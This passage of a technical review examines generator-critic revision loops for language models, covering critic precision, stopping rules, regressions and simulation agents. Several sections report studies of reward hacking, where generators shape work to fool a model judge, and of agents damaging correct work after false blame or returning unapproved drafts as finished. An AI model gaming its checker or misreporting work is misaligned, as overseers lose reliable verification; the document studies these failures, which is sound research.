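|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 56.4 | 10.3 | 84.6% |
| 2 | 88.9 | 75.2 | 13.7 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 14.9 | 84.6% |
| None | 100 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 84.6% |

Redrafting until the critic approves everything cuts the number of wrong drafts from 40 to about 15. But the number of errors the critic can't detect rises from 10 to 15, because the generator has to redo 33 tasks and about 15 percent of them end with a new draft that contains such an error.

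With targeted repair, the generator keeps the rejected draft and corrects only the fault that the critic named. The loop then ends with about 10 wrong drafts, compared with 15 for redrafting. The 29.7 drafts with visible errors become right, and the 3.6 right drafts that the critic rejected stay right, provided the needless revision does no harm. The 10 invisible errors remain because the critic approved those drafts at the first check. Repair would lose its advantage if more than about 15 percent of the 33 revised drafts came out with a new error that the critic couldn't see. Real revisions do sometimes introduce errors, as the next section describes.

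Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether a critic's precision predicts how much redrafting helps. They defined "verifier gain" as the critic's precision minus the generator's own accuracy, which would be 24.6 points in the example. For 144 pairs of small open-weight models, they let the generator try up to ten times until the critic accepted an answer. The measured improvement followed the predicted gain more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts. So a designer can estimate the benefit of a redrafting loop before running it, from a single round of checks on work already labeled correct or incorrect.

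### Easy tasks leave the loop first

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances put a ceiling on what redrafting can achieve. They had language models write many programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, and used the benchmarks' original tests as the critic and a much larger set of hidden tests as the oracle. A model that kept writing programs until one passed the original tests would eventually reach an accuracy equal to the precision of those tests. Several weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of retries, because their ceiling was below it.

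Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong when the model was weaker. Iyengar measured a, the share of wrong programs that pass. On the original HumanEval tests, a rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because the share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on q. GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct than Vicuna-7B's.

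The data of Stroebl and colleagues contradict the fresh-draw calculation in one respect. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts instead of staying constant, because tasks differ in difficulty. The generator solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts and they leave the loop, so later approvals come mostly from hard tasks, on which more of the drafts are wrong.

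To include this effect in the 100-draft example, suppose the generator gets 95 percent of its drafts right on 50 easy tasks and 25 percent on 50 hard ones. The average is still 60 percent, and if the critic's error rates are the same as before, the first check again approves 66.7 drafts, of which 84.6 percent are right. But only 66 percent of the drafts approved in the second round are right, and 57 percent in the third. If the loop runs until the critic has approved a draft for every task, about 23 of the approved drafts are wrong, compared with 15 when all tasks are equally hard.

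Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured a similar decline on mathematics problems. Human experts checked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the answers accepted on the second attempt, 28 percent were wrong. This rose to 35 percent for three or four attempts and 49 percent for five to eight. Two language models that judged the same answers found the same trend, but one reported about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter. A team that audits approved work with another model may therefore underestimate how many errors remain.

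Redrafting can also achieve less when problems vary in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solves the average problem in one set of 128 competition mathematics problems 27 percent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer to 96 percent of them. Iyengar found that ten attempts included a right answer to 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

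How many rounds are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty c for each accepted wrong one, and counted a task with no accepted program as zero. With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough c, the best number was zero. Under this scoring, an approval that is right with probability p is worth an average of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). For c = 4 the threshold is 80 percent. In the example with easy and hard tasks, first-round approvals clear that threshold and second-round approvals don't, so the loop should stop after one round. For c = 1 the threshold is 50 percent and the loop can continue.

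The best limit on attempts also varied between models, so a limit that suits one generator may not suit another. As attempts increased, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Loops that revise without a gate

Some loops have no approval step. The model revises its answer in every round, and the loop returns the last version. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe such revision with two rates. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after a revision. The critique score, CS, is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. If Acc(t) is the share of right answers after t revisions, then

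```
Acc(t+1) = Acc(t) × CL + (1 − Acc(t)) × CS
```

If both rates stay constant, accuracy settles where another revision no longer changes it. Setting Acc(t+1) equal to Acc(t) and solving gives

```
limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)
```

Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by CL − CS. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts above the limit loses accuracy with every revision.

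GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent after one round of revision. The model kept 96.8 percent of its right answers (its CL) and repaired 23.9 percent of its wrong ones (its CS). The spoiled answers lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while the repaired ones raised it by only 1.5. If these rates stayed the same, the formula predicts that accuracy would fall to 91.1 percent after two rounds, 90.3 after three and eventually 88.2. Llama 3 8B, which started much lower, rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent in one round, and its predicted limit is 84.4.

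Revision lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy even though the model was over seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, because it had so few wrong answers to correct. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this base-rate effect matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

Asking the model to be more critical can make the result worse. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its mathematics answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected (CS) rose from 44.9 to 47.9 percent, but the share of correct answers it kept (CL) fell from 91.7 to 77.7 percent. Together, these changes lower the predicted limit on accuracy from 84 to 68 percent. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered CS, raised CL and left the limit at about 84 percent.

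Most of the evidence that the rates stay constant comes from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team. They measured CL and CS in a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models on eight benchmarks. The predictions were close to the measured curves. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0 to 100 percent, its accuracy always ended at the same level. They plotted the two rates round by round only for that model, and both stayed nearly constant. Accuracy often changes little after the first revision, so a close fit in later rounds is fairly weak evidence that the rates are constant.

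The set-up also favoured constant rates, because the model saw only its latest answer and had no record of how many rounds had passed. A loop like *Self-Refine* doesn't meet that condition, because it keeps every earlier draft in view. Other experiments suggest that the rates change. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy usually levels off after one or two rounds, and that open-ended answers drift in meaning as revisions accumulate, so right answers turn wrong more often. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their own answers and revised those they rejected. Over successive rounds, they became less able to recognise the right answers still in the loop. This is probably another case of easy items leaving first, since an answer that the model readily recognises as right isn't checked again. In the approval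 formula, r rises from round to round.

A gate changes both rates. If a critic approves 94 percent of correct drafts, only the other 6 percent go through a revision that could spoil them, so CL moves closer to 1. The gate also prevents revision of wrong drafts that the critic accepts, which lowers CS. With an oracle that stops the loop at every correct answer, as in the early studies that used the answer key, CL is 1 and the limit is 100 percent. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment.

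### Five rules for stopping

| Rule | The loop stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The critic approves the draft | Errors the critic can't see pass at once, and a very strict critic may never approve |
| Round limit | A fixed number of rounds has run | The rule ignores the draft |
| No further change | Successive drafts mean nearly the same | A wrong draft can be stable |
| No further gain | A quality score stops rising | Scoring every round is expensive, and scores are noisy |
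| Outside test | The draft passes a test suite or another independent check | The test may not cover the error |

Many systems combine approval with a round limit. *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that automate scientific research from hypothesis to experiment. The critic returns "pass" or "revise", and the loop ends on a pass or when the retries run out (two by default).

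*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared most of these rules on the same drafts. A writer agent answered questions that required facts from several passages, and a critic agent commented on each draft. Shrivastava ran the loop for six rounds on each of 60 test questions, saved every draft, and worked out where each rule would have stopped. A model judge scored the drafts from 0 to 1 on measures such as faithfulness to the passages. The six-round drafts averaged 0.670. Usage is measured in tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

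| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Score, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval, or six rounds | 6.0 | same | same |
| No further change in meaning | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Approval, no change or no gain | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

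Using the critic's approval as the stopping rule saved nothing, because the loop ran to the limit anyway. Under the "no further change" rule, each draft was converted into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the loop stopped when the distance between successive drafts stayed below a threshold for two rounds. This rule cut costs by 38 percent without a detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds preserved quality equally well and cost less. Checking whether each draft had improved more than doubled the cost, because the judge had to score every draft.

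Stopping at the first draft scored highest of all the practical rules, although its lead over running six rounds could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The questions had short answers, which left little for revision to improve. The same 8-billion-parameter model served as writer, critic and judge, so a loop with a stronger critic might do better.

Shrivastava concludes that stopping early is easy and that finding the best round is the open problem, because running all six rounds scores 0.115 lower than picking the best-scoring round in hindsight. Some of that gap is probably an artefact of picking the highest of six noisy scores, which would be above average even if all six drafts were equally good.

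An earlier version of the project claimed that the loop would always converge because each revision was a Banach contraction, a mathematical operation that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such an operation always leads to the same final point, whatever the start, but proving this for the loop would not have shown that the final draft was right. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that such a factor exists for a language model, and because the same input can produce different outputs. The paper now proves only that the loop stops, which follows from the round limit. In the test data, the distance between successive drafts shrank on average, but it shrank at every step in only about 5 percent of the runs.

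### How many clean passes

The natural point to stop an audit for defects is when a pass finds none. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes such an audit of a working system in which seven groups of agents process software tickets. The system's specification was eight instruction files totaling 7,152 lines. Claude agents checked the files for seven kinds of inconsistency, and fixes followed each round. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, 51 in total.

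If the team had stopped when the count fell to two in the fourth round, it would have left 14 of those defects in place. In one of them, found only in the eighth round, one group of agents wrote a field called "priority_score", and the next group looked for "fix_priority". Calboreanu considers this the most consequential defect of the audit, because the system could have failed without an error message.

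The defect count rose and fell partly because the audit changed. The agents read one file at a time in the first two rounds and didn't start reading all eight together until the sixth, and an agent that sees only one file can't notice that it conflicts with another. Some fixes also created new inconsistencies. A single thorough pass over all the files might have found many of the defects sooner, but Calboreanu didn't run one for comparison.

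The audit stopped after one clean pass, and Calboreanu recommends two in a row for future audits. A second pass helps if the auditor misses defects at random. In a separate test with five planted defects, Claude missed a conflict between two files in one of three runs. At that rate, two independent passes would both miss it one time in nine. But Grok, from another developer, missed a different defect in all three of its runs, and more passes by Grok would probably not have found it. Calboreanu therefore treats a clean pass as evidence of consistency under the checklist, not of correctness.

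Repeated approval has the same limit, since under the odds formula more verdicts help only if they raise (1 − r)/a. Iyengar compared one verdict from a pool of eight model judges with a majority vote over nine verdicts. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The proportional increase was larger for wrong answers, so approval by vote was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than approval from a single verdict. A third of the wrong answers had approval from at least six of the eight judges. On difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the vote raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers per question.

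### Recording work as "not approved"

If a loop reaches its round limit without approving a draft, the draft it returns is much less reliable than an approved one. In the 100-draft example, only 3.6 of the 33.3 rejected drafts are right, or 11 percent. With a limit of three rounds and fresh redrafts, about four tasks in 100 reach the limit without approval. If the loop returns those drafts without marking them as rejected, the user can't tell that they have an 11 percent chance of being right instead of the 85 percent chance of an approved draft.

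Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt when the critic had accepted none, which makes sense in an experiment that measures average accuracy. In practice, whether to do this depends on how much harm wrong work does. Stroebl and colleagues score a task without an accepted program as zero. On that scale, if a wrong draft does four times as much harm as a right one does good, presenting an unapproved draft as finished work has an expected value of about −3.5.

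A draft that the critic rejects may still be correct, however. In one of Iyengar's tests, an agent made a single attempt at each of a set of real software problems, and 32.5 percent of its fixes worked. When a model judge filtered the fixes and the agent got no second attempt, only 25.1 percent of the problems ended with an accepted fix that worked, because the judge rejected the other working fixes. A person who receives an unapproved draft and the critic's remaining objections can still rescue such work.

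The record also shows whether the critic is working as intended. In Shrivastava's experiment, the critic's approval almost never ended the loop, which a log that marked every run as "finished" would have hidden. Shrivastava's program instead returns the draft with the reason for stopping, which is approval, no further change, no further gain or the round limit. Only the first of these is an approval, since a draft that has stopped changing may still be wrong. The record should also include the number of rounds, because on a mixture of easy and hard tasks an approval in the third round is weaker evidence than one in the first.

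## How revision repairs work and how it damages it

After the critic detects an error and rejects the draft, the generator still has to interpret the feedback, correct the fault and leave everything else unchanged. In the 100-draft example, targeted repair was assumed to do all three. In practice, some faults survive many revisions, and revision sometimes breaks work that was right.

### Errors that yield to revision

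A program that won't run is usually easier to repair than one that runs and gives a wrong answer. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models write short Python programs for 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. When a program failed its tests, the model received the task, its last program and the error message, and could revise up to four times. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two revisions produced 76 to 95 percent of the gain.

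On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77 percent of undefined-name errors, 66 percent of syntax errors and 45 percent of wrong answers. The error message for an undefined name includes the name, while a failed test may show only that the result was wrong. Some revisions replaced one error with another. One model's five attempts at a problem produced a wrong answer, an undefined name, two more wrong answers and a program that ran out of time.

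Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, tested four models on the 32 problems from the LeetCode programming site that the models had failed most often. Each model had up to ten attempts and could see all its earlier programs and the feedback on them. An error counted as fixed if the next version passed more test cases, so a "fixed" program could still be wrong.

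| Error | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not compile | None occurred | 15 of 17 |
| Program crashes | 24 of 29 | 4 of 17 |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 | 215 of 612 |
| Program too slow | 22 of 118 | 24 of 112 |

Zhang and Kothari conclude that syntax and runtime errors are easy to fix, but ten of the 17 Java crashes came from GPT-4.1 mini, which fixed none of them. The two models trained to reason at length fixed 56 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 27 percent for the other two. Slow programs often needed a different algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten versions of one program that each passed over 99 percent of the tests, but all ten exceeded the time limit.

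In both studies, the feedback came from the same tests that graded the work, so it was never a false alarm, and the loop could not stop early on a program that would fail those tests. A language-model critic can make both errors. The studies also used older models, and today's models probably repair more.

Repair tends to improve only what the feedback measures. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that write kernels, small programs for graphics processors that are written for speed. Over the rounds of one such system, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2 to 30.7 percent, while the average speedup of the correct ones over the standard version fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. This was mainly because newly repaired kernels were slower, with an average speedup of only 1.16 times after the first revision. One became correct after two revisions but ran at less than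 a tenth of the standard speed. The error messages identified what was broken, but the feedback didn't include any guidance on making a kernel fast.

The generator also needs access to the specification while it revises. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn revisions in which the model received only its previous output and a short instruction such as "improve it". On 50 coding problems, the stronger models did best on the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90 percent with one of the prompts. Their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Without the original task, a model could not check whether a change still met the requirements.

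### Regressions and oscillation

In the car-park example, the generator would cause a regression if it rewrote the whole function to add the daily maximum and accidentally removed the free half hour.

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, counted such regressions in infrastructure code, which describes the servers, storage and permissions a cloud provider should set up. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote code for 458 requests under various prompts and settings, and revised it up to five times. The checker was Checkov, a fixed program that tests code against security rules, such as a requirement that storage be encrypted.

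Across 5,968 series of drafts, Agyekum and Santos found 2,639 cases in which a rule passed in one draft and failed in the next. These regressions affected 13.8 percent of the series. Under a stricter count, there were 282, in 3.3 percent of the series.

The counts differ because one rule can apply to several parts of the code. If a draft sets up one encrypted storage area and one unencrypted one, the encryption rule both passes and fails. The broad count records a regression if the rule passed anywhere before the revision and fails anywhere after it, so it includes this draft even if neither storage area changes. The strict count requires the rule to pass everywhere before and fail everywhere after, so it misses a revision that removes encryption from one of two encrypted areas. The true number lies between the two.

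Revisions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In 79 percent of the revisions with a regression, the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources. This suggests that smaller edits are safer, although difficult requests may cause both large rewrites and more mistakes.

Later revisions reversed 36.6 percent of the regressions, usually in the next round. In the remaining cases, the rule was still failing when the loop ended.

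Some rules oscillated, passing, failing and passing again, or the reverse. Agyekum and Santos report oscillation in 28.5 percent of the series but recorded regressions in only 13.8 percent. These figures appear to conflict, because a rule can't oscillate without going from pass to fail. The oscillation count may include changes across drafts that Checkov couldn't read, which the regression count left out, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

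The average share of rules passed rose from 73.2 percent in the first draft to 83.1 percent after three revisions and 83.4 percent after four, then fell to 82.6 percent after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three. The small gain from the fourth revision supports their advice better than the drop after the fifth does, because series left the loop once they passed every rule, and the last average covers only the 1,029 series that had not yet done so.

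### False accusations

Critics sometimes find fault with correct work. Farrag's critics wrote the fixes themselves, and some of the fixes they proposed for correct programs broke them. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied what an agent does when someone else blames its correct work for a problem.

Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. In each one, the agent either inherits correct work or completes and verifies it, and then sees a false claim, in a message or a file, that the work caused a later failure. The agent can find records that support the work, but the fact that would refute the claim is on a system it can't reach. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. To measure damage, Mao and colleagues replayed events that depended on the work, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and counted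 how many failed.

All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs, from 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made a harmful change. Qwen 3.5 9B damaged work in 60 percent of runs, and 95 percent of those runs followed this pattern. Stronger models often found evidence in favour of the work and changed it anyway. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in 19.7 percent of runs, and in more than half of those it first cited such evidence. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no replacement for its security certificate, then removed the certificate's settings and cut off secure access to the site.

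Agents more often cited the evidence and still did damage with work they had just completed than with inherited work. The share of such runs was 3.75 points higher, although the average amount of harm was about one point lower. In a generator-critic loop, the draft under criticism is nearly always one the generator has just finished.

These rates probably overstate the danger in an ordinary loop. None of the accusations came from a reviewing agent, and Mao and colleagues designed them so that the accused agent couldn't check them. A generator can usually check a critic's objection against the specification or by running the program. The results apply more directly to objections the generator can't check, such as those about how another team's system behaves.

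### Interrupting work in progress

Some critics watch an agent while it works and step in when they expect it to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues trained a small model to do this for agents that answer questions using facts from several web pages. When the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and had it try again.

The critic was accurate by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that 94 percent of the time, it gave a random step from a run that would fail a higher risk of failure than a random step from a run that would succeed. Guessing would score 0.5. Yet with the critic switched on, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64 to 38 percent and Qwen3 8B's fell from 57.0 to 53.3 percent, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70.3 percent.

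AUROC measures how well a critic ranks runs by risk, which leaves out what the agent does after an interruption. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that the critic's interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Then

```
change in success rate = p r − (1 − p) d
```

Intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). The same trade-off applies to revising finished drafts, where r corresponds to the critique score from the previous section and 1 − d to the confidence level.

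In a pilot, Qwen3 8B failed 89 percent of simulated household tasks. Revision repaired about 12 percent of its failures (r) and damaged about 56 percent of its successes (d). At those rates, revision helps only if the agent fails more than 82 percent of its tasks, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points for this agent. The best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points, and the clearest gain in the full test was 2.8. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only 36 percent of its tasks would lose about 32 points. Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before deciding whether to use it. They checked this advice only on the household tasks, and r and d varied a great deal between agents.

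Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruption itself. In one comparison, Qwen3 8B succeeded on 57 percent of the questions without interruptions, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent with random interruptions at the same rate. Nearly all the damage followed interruptions at the first or second step, when the agent was about to answer correctly but abandoned its answer. More detailed feedback did not reliably help. When a specific explanation replaced a generic warning, Qwen3 8B did somewhat better, but MiniMax-M2.1 fell further, from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

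### Earlier errors in the context

Keeping earlier drafts in view, as *Self-Refine* did, is risky because wrong drafts can lead a model into similar errors, as *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found. The study gave 11 reasoning models moderately difficult problems, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions that the model had to check before writing its own.

Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics, and some lost far more on other tasks. GPT-OSS-20B answered 47.0 percent of a set of science questions correctly when it saw no earlier solution and 16.9 percent after seeing one wrong solution. Stronger models were less susceptible. After seeing one wrong solution, GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of the four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four.

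Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. Some models recovered when they worked out for themselves that it was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B remained well below its normal accuracy even then. To see what the models were taking from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of calculations, so they could count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were.

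The damage from revision can build up over a loop. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its last answer, its accuracy declined from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate with more answers.

Arimbur's models were also shown a wrong draft, but they improved. The feedback may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues' models were told at most that the draft was wrong, while Arimbur's received an error message about the specific program. A critic that rejects a draft without locating the fault may give the generator little except a bad example.

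### Work shaped to the critic

A generator that revises until a critic approves may learn to pass the critic's checks without meeting the specification. If the critic of the parking function always tested an eight-hour stay, a generator could pass by returning 10 pounds for exactly 480 minutes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent to deceive.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated reward hacking in a revision loop. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge, and revised 23 college application essays five times each. Human readers scored every version with the same rubric as the judge. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers', which fell in the final revision. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising.

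A second copy of the judge, which was given one essay at a time and none of the conversation, produced scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the exchange between author and judge. It was worse when both had three earlier rounds in context than when both had one. When they had different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

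*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised a model's prompt to raise its score from a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of them. This raised the score without adding any meaning. The judge was also less reliable than it had first appeared. It agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

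The clearest recent measurements come from training, where the judge's verdicts change the model itself and the pressure to satisfy the judge is much stronger than in a few rounds of revision. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics with a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at 20 percent. Even a panel of judges from three model families, under a strict rule, accepted 55 percent of the resulting errors.

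A few outside checks may help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while the evaluator's reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answer for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent in a revision loop, where an independent test would check an occasional draft.

Some designers limit the number of revision rounds. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, allowed only two, because in longer loops the generator sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid and passed the checker. They don't report how often this happened.

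### Protecting work that was right

The simplest protection against a bad revision is to return the best version instead of the last. With a fixed checker such as Checkov, the returned draft can never score lower than an earlier one, though the score covers only the rules the checker tests. Returning the best version also hides regressions from anyone studying the loop. Agyekum and Santos point out that earlier studies of infrastructure code reported only the best result so far, which can't fall when a revision makes the code worse.

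Choosing the best version is harder when a model does the scoring. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect judge choosing between two complete runs would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 for a perfect critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail. Both ranges are upper limits because they assume a perfect judge or critic. If the generator has been shaping its work to the judge, the highest-scoring version may be the one furthest from what the user wants.

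Mao and colleagues tested a rule that told agents to find new, independently checkable evidence in the workspace before undoing or deleting anything already verified. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. Blocking such actions in software until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed them lowered the share to 11.9 percent. Blocking them only when the transcript showed signs of a false confession or neglected evidence lowered it to 10.8 percent.

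All the accusations in that test were false, so a rule that forbade every change would have scored perfectly. In a normal loop much of the criticism is correct, and requiring evidence could also block needed repairs. How often this would happen is unknown.

Rerunning earlier checks reveals a regression but doesn't prevent it. Checkov tested every rule after each revision, but its feedback didn't distinguish new failures from old ones. Agyekum and Santos propose pointing out rules that used to pass, or locking the code that satisfies them, but have tested neither. A loop could also reject any revision that fails a check the previous draft passed, but this might block some useful repairs, since over a third of the regressions were temporary. It would also work less well with a language-model critic, whose verdict on a requirement can change even when the work hasn't.

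There is more evidence on restarting from a clean context. In Cheng and colleagues' study, models usually did better with no draft than with a wrong one. Arimbur compared five rounds of repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval, using four models. With the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fresh attempts solved more problems (79.9 percent, against 76.8 percent for repair). Repair solved more with two of the stronger models and the same number with the third. It used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens. The fresh attempts used a more random sampling setting, so the context was not the only difference. Still, the two studies together suggest keeping the draft when the feedback locates the fault, and starting again when the feedback gives little more information than that the draft is wrong, or when revisions have stopped helping.

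Cheng and colleagues also tried two compromises. In the first, the model removed the wrong steps from the draft before continuing. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the science questions from 16.9 to 43.7 percent, close to its 47.0 percent from a clean start, but the recovery was less complete on other tasks. In the second, they trained the same model to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On a small set of competition problems, its accuracy after seeing a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, compared with 51.9 percent from a clean start before the training. The trained model was also worse at using correct drafts, which would be a drawback in a loop whose critic sometimes rejects correct work.

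## Loops in engineering simulation and design

When a program fails a test, the generator gets a signal that something needs fixing. A simulation with a load in the wrong place often gives no such signal, because the software still runs to the end and produces a plausible picture.

To turn a request in words into a simulation, an engineer or an agent first writes a problem description, which gives the object's shape, its material and its physical boundary conditions, meaning the loads on it and the supports that hold it. The software divides the shape into small elements and calculates how far each of their corners moves. For a structure that bends only slightly, it solves K u = F, where F lists the loads, u the movements, and K the stiffness of the supported object. If the supports keep the object from drifting or turning freely, this equation has exactly one solution for every F, so the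 simulation runs without errors even when a load is on the wrong edge or a support is the wrong kind. The resulting picture shows a bent object with smoothly varying stresses, and only someone who remembers where the load and supports were supposed to be would notice the mistake.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes benign, loud and silent errors. If a user asks for a simulation of moving atoms with time steps of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 femtosecond is a benign error because the physics remains sound. Using 3 femtoseconds is a silent error because it corrupts the results without causing a crash. Loud errors visibly disrupt the run, but a checker has to read the simulation script to find silent ones because they leave no trace in the output.

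Simulations that run but give wrong results seem to be common. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) cites a test in which agents operating the simulation program COMSOL wrote executable commands 88 percent of the time but rarely reached the correct value.

### Three loops around one design

Park and Chung (2026), in *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework*, describe TopOptAgents, a system that designs load-bearing shapes. Topology optimisation starts with a region and decides which parts of it to fill with material. A typical problem is to find the stiffest shape for a given amount of material:

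```
minimise     ½ uᵀ K(ρ) u
subject to   K(ρ) u = F
             amount of material ≤ limit
```

Here ρ lists how full each element is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). The optimiser adjusts ρ to minimise the energy that the load F stores in the structure by bending it, and stops when the design no longer improves. If F is wrong, the optimiser finds a good shape for the wrong load, and its progress looks normal throughout.

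In TopOptAgents, an agent called the Scientist turns the user's request into a problem description. A Planner divides the programming into tasks, a Coder writes the program, and a component without a language model runs it. Three other agents check the work as critics, though only the last is called the Critic.

| Agent | When it checks | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Before anyone writes code | The user's request and the problem description |
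| Reviewer | After each run of the program | The code, the result of the run and the problem description |
| Critic | After the optimisation finishes | The request, the description, the plan, the code and pictures of the result |

Between the Validator's approval and the Critic's review, the Planner, Coder and Reviewer all rely on the Scientist's description, and no agent receives the user's request. Any mistake left in the description therefore spreads to the plan, the program and the finished shape.

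The Reviewer handles the errors that are easiest to find, because they stop the program. In one run, the Coder called a function that does not exist in the simulation library. The Reviewer saw from the error message that the line was unnecessary, the Coder deleted it, and the next run succeeded. In another run, the Reviewer's own suggestion caused a new error, but this also stopped the program, and the loop corrected it. Bad feedback does limited damage here because each failed run exposes the next error.

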